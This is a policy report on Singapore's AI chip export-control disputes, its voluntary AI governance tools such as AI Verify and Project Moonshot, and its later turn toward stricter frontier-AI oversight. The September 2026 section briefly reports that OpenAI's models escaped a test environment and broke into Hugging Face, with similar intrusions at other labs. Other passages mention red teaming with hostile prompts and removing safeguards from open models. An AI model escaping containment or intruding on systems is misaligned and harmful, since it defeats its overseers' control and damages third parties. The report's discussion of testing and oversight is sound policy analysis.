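Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025, and looked into whether Megaspeed had made false declarations when it bought servers. In June 2025 American officials inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed in Singapore and checked how it was using the chips. In Indonesia, officials who searched a subsidiary's premises found server racks without the processors, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was checking whether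 imported chips had left the country, and if so, whether legally. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that month that her government's investigation was continuing, according to *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026).

Wong has said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. The government does this through its own laws on fraud and false declarations. In February 2025, for example, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the machines would go. Wong also said that American officials could come and check how companies in Singapore use their chips.

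This distinction makes sense because a small trading state that enforced every large country's sanctions would soon have to choose between its customers, and China is one of the biggest. But the distinction is small when Singapore prosecutes companies for lying to American suppliers about their end users, and it will shrink further if American inspections become routine. The bureau has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, so Singapore isn't entirely free to choose how much to cooperate.

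Singapore wants what its ministers call "trusted access", a dependable way for legitimate local users to get American technology. Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, on 17 November, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements. On 27 November Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said he had not confirmed whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Singapore. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). The licence requirement still stands, and the bureau is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

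### Does the exemption favour American cloud companies?

The exemption gives American companies an advantage, though Singapore already relied on them heavily. The rule may change very little for ordinary AI adoption, because most local firms that use AI rent it through a cloud service and have no plans to buy their own processors. A bank that rents chips from Microsoft can carry on as before, as can the 350 companies in the Enterprise Compute Initiative, whose four cloud partners are all American.

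The licensing rule matters more to organisations that want chips of their own. Singtel, a telecoms company whose largest shareholder is Temasek, rents out Nvidia processors in competition with the American clouds, and its supplier now needs a licence to provide new ones. The supplier of a public machine such as ASPIRE 2B also needs a licence for any covered chips that had not arrived by November. State ownership helped Singapore to build an airline and shipyards, but it does not bring an exemption from the rule, which depends on where the parent company has its headquarters.

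The rule could also affect how Singapore allocates electricity. In the next call for applications, an American bidder can promise to fill its data centre with the latest chips by a certain date, but a Singaporean or Japanese bidder can promise this only if the United States grants a licence in time. Officials who judge bids by their economic benefits would have good reason to prefer the American one, even if they did not intend to favour it. Buying Chinese chips instead would be risky, because the bureau warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere could breach American export rules.

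Singapore does have bargaining power, because American companies need its electricity as much as it needs their chips. Under the new law, IMDA can enforce the commitments they make in return for it. The government could require a winning bidder to reserve some capacity for local researchers. That would secure access, but the chips would still belong to companies subject to American law.

Singapore's reliance on American cloud providers will depend mostly on licensing, and the new rule is only two weeks old, so it is too soon to judge how much that reliance will grow. If the bureau approves Singaporean buyers within days, the exemption will do little more than save American firms some paperwork. If approvals take months, customers who need chips now will go to AWS or Microsoft, and many will stay because moving a working system back is expensive.

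## How does Singapore govern AI without a general AI law?

Singapore has no single binding AI law. Its light-touch approach relies on existing laws, guidance from industry regulators, and voluntary frameworks and testing tools. A company that runs an untested hiring model therefore breaks no AI law, although the operator of the data centre hosting the model can face a fine of 10% of its local turnover for breaking its licence conditions.

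### Laws, sector guidelines and voluntary frameworks

Many existing laws apply to AI without mentioning it. The Personal Data Protection Act covers personal records that a company feeds to a model. The coming Workplace Fairness Act will require fair hiring whether a manager or an algorithm reads the applications, and police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams. MDDI (2025) also pointed parliament to laws on specific abuses, such as a ban on digitally manipulated videos of election candidates. Such laws don't go out of date when the technology changes. But they mostly work after someone has noticed a harm, and a rejected job applicant, for example, rarely knows that a model scored her.

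Finance has the most developed sector rules. On 7 October 2026 MAS, the financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to every financial institution and all types of AI. Institutions must have oversight and risk management systems in place by October 2027, and controls over each system's life cycle, from data to monitoring, by October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS had first proposed a single 12-month transition period, so firms got an extra year for the life cycle controls, which are the harder part. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that banks also stay accountable for AI they buy from third parties. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS takes compliance into account when it assesses a bank's risk. Because MAS also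 licenses banks, few would want to ignore its guidelines. The health ministry updated its AI guidelines in 2026.

The Model AI Governance Frameworks cover everyone else and are voluntary. The privacy regulator released the first in January 2019, ten months before NAIS 1. Its principles are that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that systems should put people first. To decide how closely a human should be involved, a company weighs how likely a wrong decision is and how much harm it would do. It then chooses whether a person approves each decision, supervises and can take over, or leaves the system to run alone. For example, an online shop can let software recommend shoes without human approval, but a hospital should have a doctor confirm an AI system's diagnosis.

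The 2024 framework for generative AI added guidance on problems that recommendation systems don't have, such as labelling synthetic images and dividing responsibility between a model's developer and the company that builds on it. The January 2026 framework covers agents. Its main advice, as MDDI (2026) summarised it in May, is that a person should review any high-stakes or irreversible action, and that users should know when they are dealing with an agent and what data it can reach. For example, a shop's agent might pay small refunds by itself but wait for a person to approve any above S$500.

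### Testing a loan model with AI Verify

AI Verify is a framework and software toolkit that organisations use to test their own AI systems against stated principles. The privacy regulator drafted it in 2021, and IMDA launched it in May 2022 after consulting companies including DBS Bank, Google and Singapore Airlines. In June 2023 the government published the code and started the AI Verify Foundation to develop it further. The foundation now has more than 250 corporate members.

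The framework has eleven principles. A company answers process checks on all of them, and the toolkit runs software tests on three.

| Principle | Process checks | Software test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | 10 | |
| Safety | 17 | |
| Security | 14 | |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | 4 | |
| Accountability | 14 | |
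| Human agency and oversight | 9 | |
| Inclusive growth, social and environmental well-being | 6 | |

A process check is a question about how the company works, with a note of the evidence that would support the answer. For example, one transparency check in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers whether the company has an in-house policy on what to tell consumers about the system, and the evidence is the policy document. These checks show whether a company has procedures but provide much less evidence about whether the procedures work.

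The software tests examine the model itself. Suppose a bank is testing a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank gives the toolkit the model file and a set of past cases, and marks which columns hold the correct answer and the customer's sex. The toolkit runs the cases through the model and records the decisions without looking at the code. The invented figures below are for 2,000 past borrowers.

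| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 700 | 600 |
| Borrowers the model would approve | 600 | 480 |
| Approved borrowers who repaid | 560 | 450 |

The toolkit's fairness measures include statistical parity and equal opportunity, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Verify testing ecosystem*. Statistical parity compares approval rates for everyone, and equal opportunity compares them only for people who repaid:

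Statistical parity gap = 600/1,000 − 480/1,000 = 60% − 48% = 12 points

Equal opportunity gap = 560/700 − 450/600 = 80% − 75% = 5 points

A third measure, overall accuracy, shows no gap between men and women. The model judges 820 of the men correctly (560 good borrowers approved and 260 bad ones refused) and 820 of the women (450 approved and 370 refused). The bank has to decide which of these measures matters and how large a gap it will accept.

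For explainability, the toolkit can use SHAP, which takes the difference between one customer's score and the average score and attributes part of it to each input. If the average is 0.54 and a refused customer scored 0.35, SHAP might attribute −0.12 to her income and −0.07 to a short job history, which add up to the difference of −0.19. The robustness test alters the inputs slightly and measures accuracy again. If small changes in recorded income cut accuracy from 82% to 70%, the bank should worry about typing errors in its income records.

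The toolkit then puts the test results and the process checks into a report, which the bank can show to customers or keep private. AI Verify has no pass mark, and its developers don't guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. The bank can hire an outside tester or do everything itself, including choosing the data. In this example the data cover only people who received a loan, so the test can't show whether the bank wrongly rejected other applicants.

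### Chatbots are harder to test

A chatbot can produce almost any answer, unlike a loan model, which gives one of two. In 2024, the foundation released Project Moonshot, an open-source tool for testing language models and applications built on them. It runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, and automated red teaming, in which software sends hostile prompts to provoke a bad response. IMDA finalised a Starter Kit in 2026 to help companies choose tests. Its 2025 draft covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and prompts designed to defeat the safeguards.

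Companies can also have independent firms test their applications in the foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The Singapore government counted 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The sandbox grew out of a 2025 pilot that matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. Changi General Hospital, one of the 17, had a tool that summarises colonoscopy reports and suggests when the patient should come back. The hospital can't use a general benchmark to check that date, because the right date depends on the findings in the report and on the hospital's own guidelines.

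The pilot's participants ran into this problem repeatedly. Nobody had a suitable set of test cases ready, so testers and users had to build them. Checking only the final answer could miss a mistake in an earlier step. Language models could grade large numbers of answers cheaply, but people had to check the grading. These difficulties suggest why IMDA has not set a pass mark for chatbots, since a single score would mean little across a hospital, a bank and an airline.

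### Trust as industrial policy

The government expects AI governance to help the industry grow. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, calls trust essential for any technology that people regularly rely on, and uncertainty about whether AI agents are reliable holds some companies back. Clear guidance with no approval process is also attractive to foreign firms choosing where to try a new product.

Testing could become an industry too. In the 2026 Update, the government set out to make Singapore a regional hub for AI testing and assurance. The sandbox brings testing firms early customers, much as the EDB once found tenants for Jurong. The government is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI. If other countries adopt it, testers in Singapore will already know it well.

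Demand for AI testing is weak because nobody in Singapore has to buy it, whereas accountants have steady audit work because company law requires audits. Thirty applications is a small market in a country where nearly a quarter of small firms use AI. These figures also cast some doubt on the idea that official assurance drives adoption, since most small firms that use AI took up off-the-shelf chatbots without waiting for a test report.

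### Objections, and what the government told parliament

Critics object that companies assess their own AI systems, with no required standard to meet and no penalty for skipping the assessment. A careless bank can ignore both AI Verify and the Model Frameworks, while a careful one will test its models anyway. Voluntary tools probably help most when companies want to behave well but don't know how, but critics worry more about careless companies.

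Another concern is that IMDA both promotes and regulates the digital industry. MAS has a similar double role in finance, where it runs AI Missions and supervises the banks that take part. The arrangement gives officials detailed knowledge of the technology, and a small country has few experts to divide between two agencies. But an agency that wants to attract AI companies to Singapore has a reason to avoid rules that might put them off, and outsiders can't easily tell when officials have decided not to propose a rule.

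Members of parliament have asked the government when it would make AI rules binding. After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks on high-risk tools. MDDI (2026) replied in February that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. In May, Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party asked what would lead the government to turn its framework for AI agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. The ministry said it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents and adjust the framework, but it did not say what would lead it to make the standards enforceable.

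The fullest answer came on 7 July, after Alex Yeo asked about the 2026 Update's statement that the government would regulate "where necessary and effective". MDDI (2026) said the need for regulation depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. The government will act where those measures fall short and officials can design a suitable response, as it did on election videos. Yeo also asked whether the government would require human oversight of automated decisions that materially affect people, such as in hiring, but the ministry did not commit to this. When Cai asked in August about mandatory rules for high-consequence agents, the ministry referred him to the July answer.

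These criteria are sensible, but without a threshold neither companies nor voters can tell when the government has met them. The government's better argument is that voluntary guidance gives regulators feedback before they write firmer rules. This happened in finance, where MAS published broad principles on fairness and accountability in 2018, reviewed how major banks used AI in 2024, consulted in late 2025 and issued its guidelines in 2026. But the process will have taken ten years by the time the last of the guidelines apply, while AI agents went from demonstrations to handling payments in about two.

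### Foreign models and the Singapore Consensus

Light-touch governance is least useful for frontier models, the most capable systems, because American and Chinese companies build them elsewhere. A strict law might not help much either. A country of six million people can block a product, as Singapore's neighbours did with Grok, but it has little power to change how OpenAI trains its models. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," said K Shanmugam, the minister for national security, in AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). He had just asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to tell governments immediately when something goes wrong.

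Singapore has tried to gain influence through research. In 2024 the government designated a centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The institute studies how to test models and build safer ones, and runs joint tests with counterparts abroad. It can't compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

Singapore also benefits from good relations with both Washington and Beijing. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 specialists from 11 countries to agree on what safety researchers should work on. Their report, the Singapore Consensus, grouped the priorities into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once in use. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition in July. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and Chinese universities, all in a personal capacity.

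*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth priority, preparing society for failures and misuse, because prevention alone was proving insufficient. It puts openly downloadable models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model, and no company can recall it. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. These include "least privilege", which gives an agent only the access its task requires, and "interruptibility", which requires that people be able to stop it.

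The document sets research priorities but is not binding. Getting researchers from American and Chinese laboratories to work on the same list is still an achievement, since few other places could host them. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. This conclusion is awkward for the hosts, because IMDA officials helped to organise and write the report, yet IMDA's own frameworks contain no penalties and do not require testing.

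### A change of tone from September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic, Meta and Google reported similar intrusions over the following weeks. Singapore's ministers then began to talk differently about regulation.

On 17 September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations cover everything from building an aircraft to running an airport. She wrote that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI" (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The comparison suits the government's view that safety helps an industry grow, because people won't board a plane they don't trust. But aviation safety depends on compulsory licences, inspections and incident reports, and airlines can't certify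 their own aircraft against a checklist with no pass mark.

That month Singapore joined the European Union and about 20 other countries in a declaration on frontier AI. The signatories want binding international oversight by governments instead of corporate self-regulation, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the United Nations that it should consider a framework convention, a broad treaty like the one on climate change. "Rules do not stop us or slow us down," he said. Singapore was asking for stricter rules abroad than it has at home. This makes sense for a small state because an international rule would bind developers Singapore can't reach and wouldn't send investors to a rival city.

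Teo wrote more bluntly on 2 October that AI companies' safeguards against misuse were important but insufficient, partly because criminals can download open models and run them privately. Safeguards and human oversight should be stronger when an AI system's action could have a bigger impact, according to Chee (2026) in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*. Four days later, the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). It had not introduced a general AI bill by early December.

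The later announcements are mostly about agents and incidents. On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. He said governments get their knowledge of frontier models' safety from the developers, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). In parliament on 4 November, Tin Pei Ling called for a registry where anyone could check who owns an agent and what it may do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but said the government would first build on industry standards and then assess whether a national registry was necessary. MAS is already developing a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). MAS also plans to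 consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that on 19 November, the day after Gan announced the payments Mission, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, told consumers not to give agents their bank login details, because the safeguards were not yet good enough. The Mission is meant to develop those safeguards in trials, so the two messages are compatible. In the meantime, consumers can still use agents this way, which MAS considers unsafe but has not banned.
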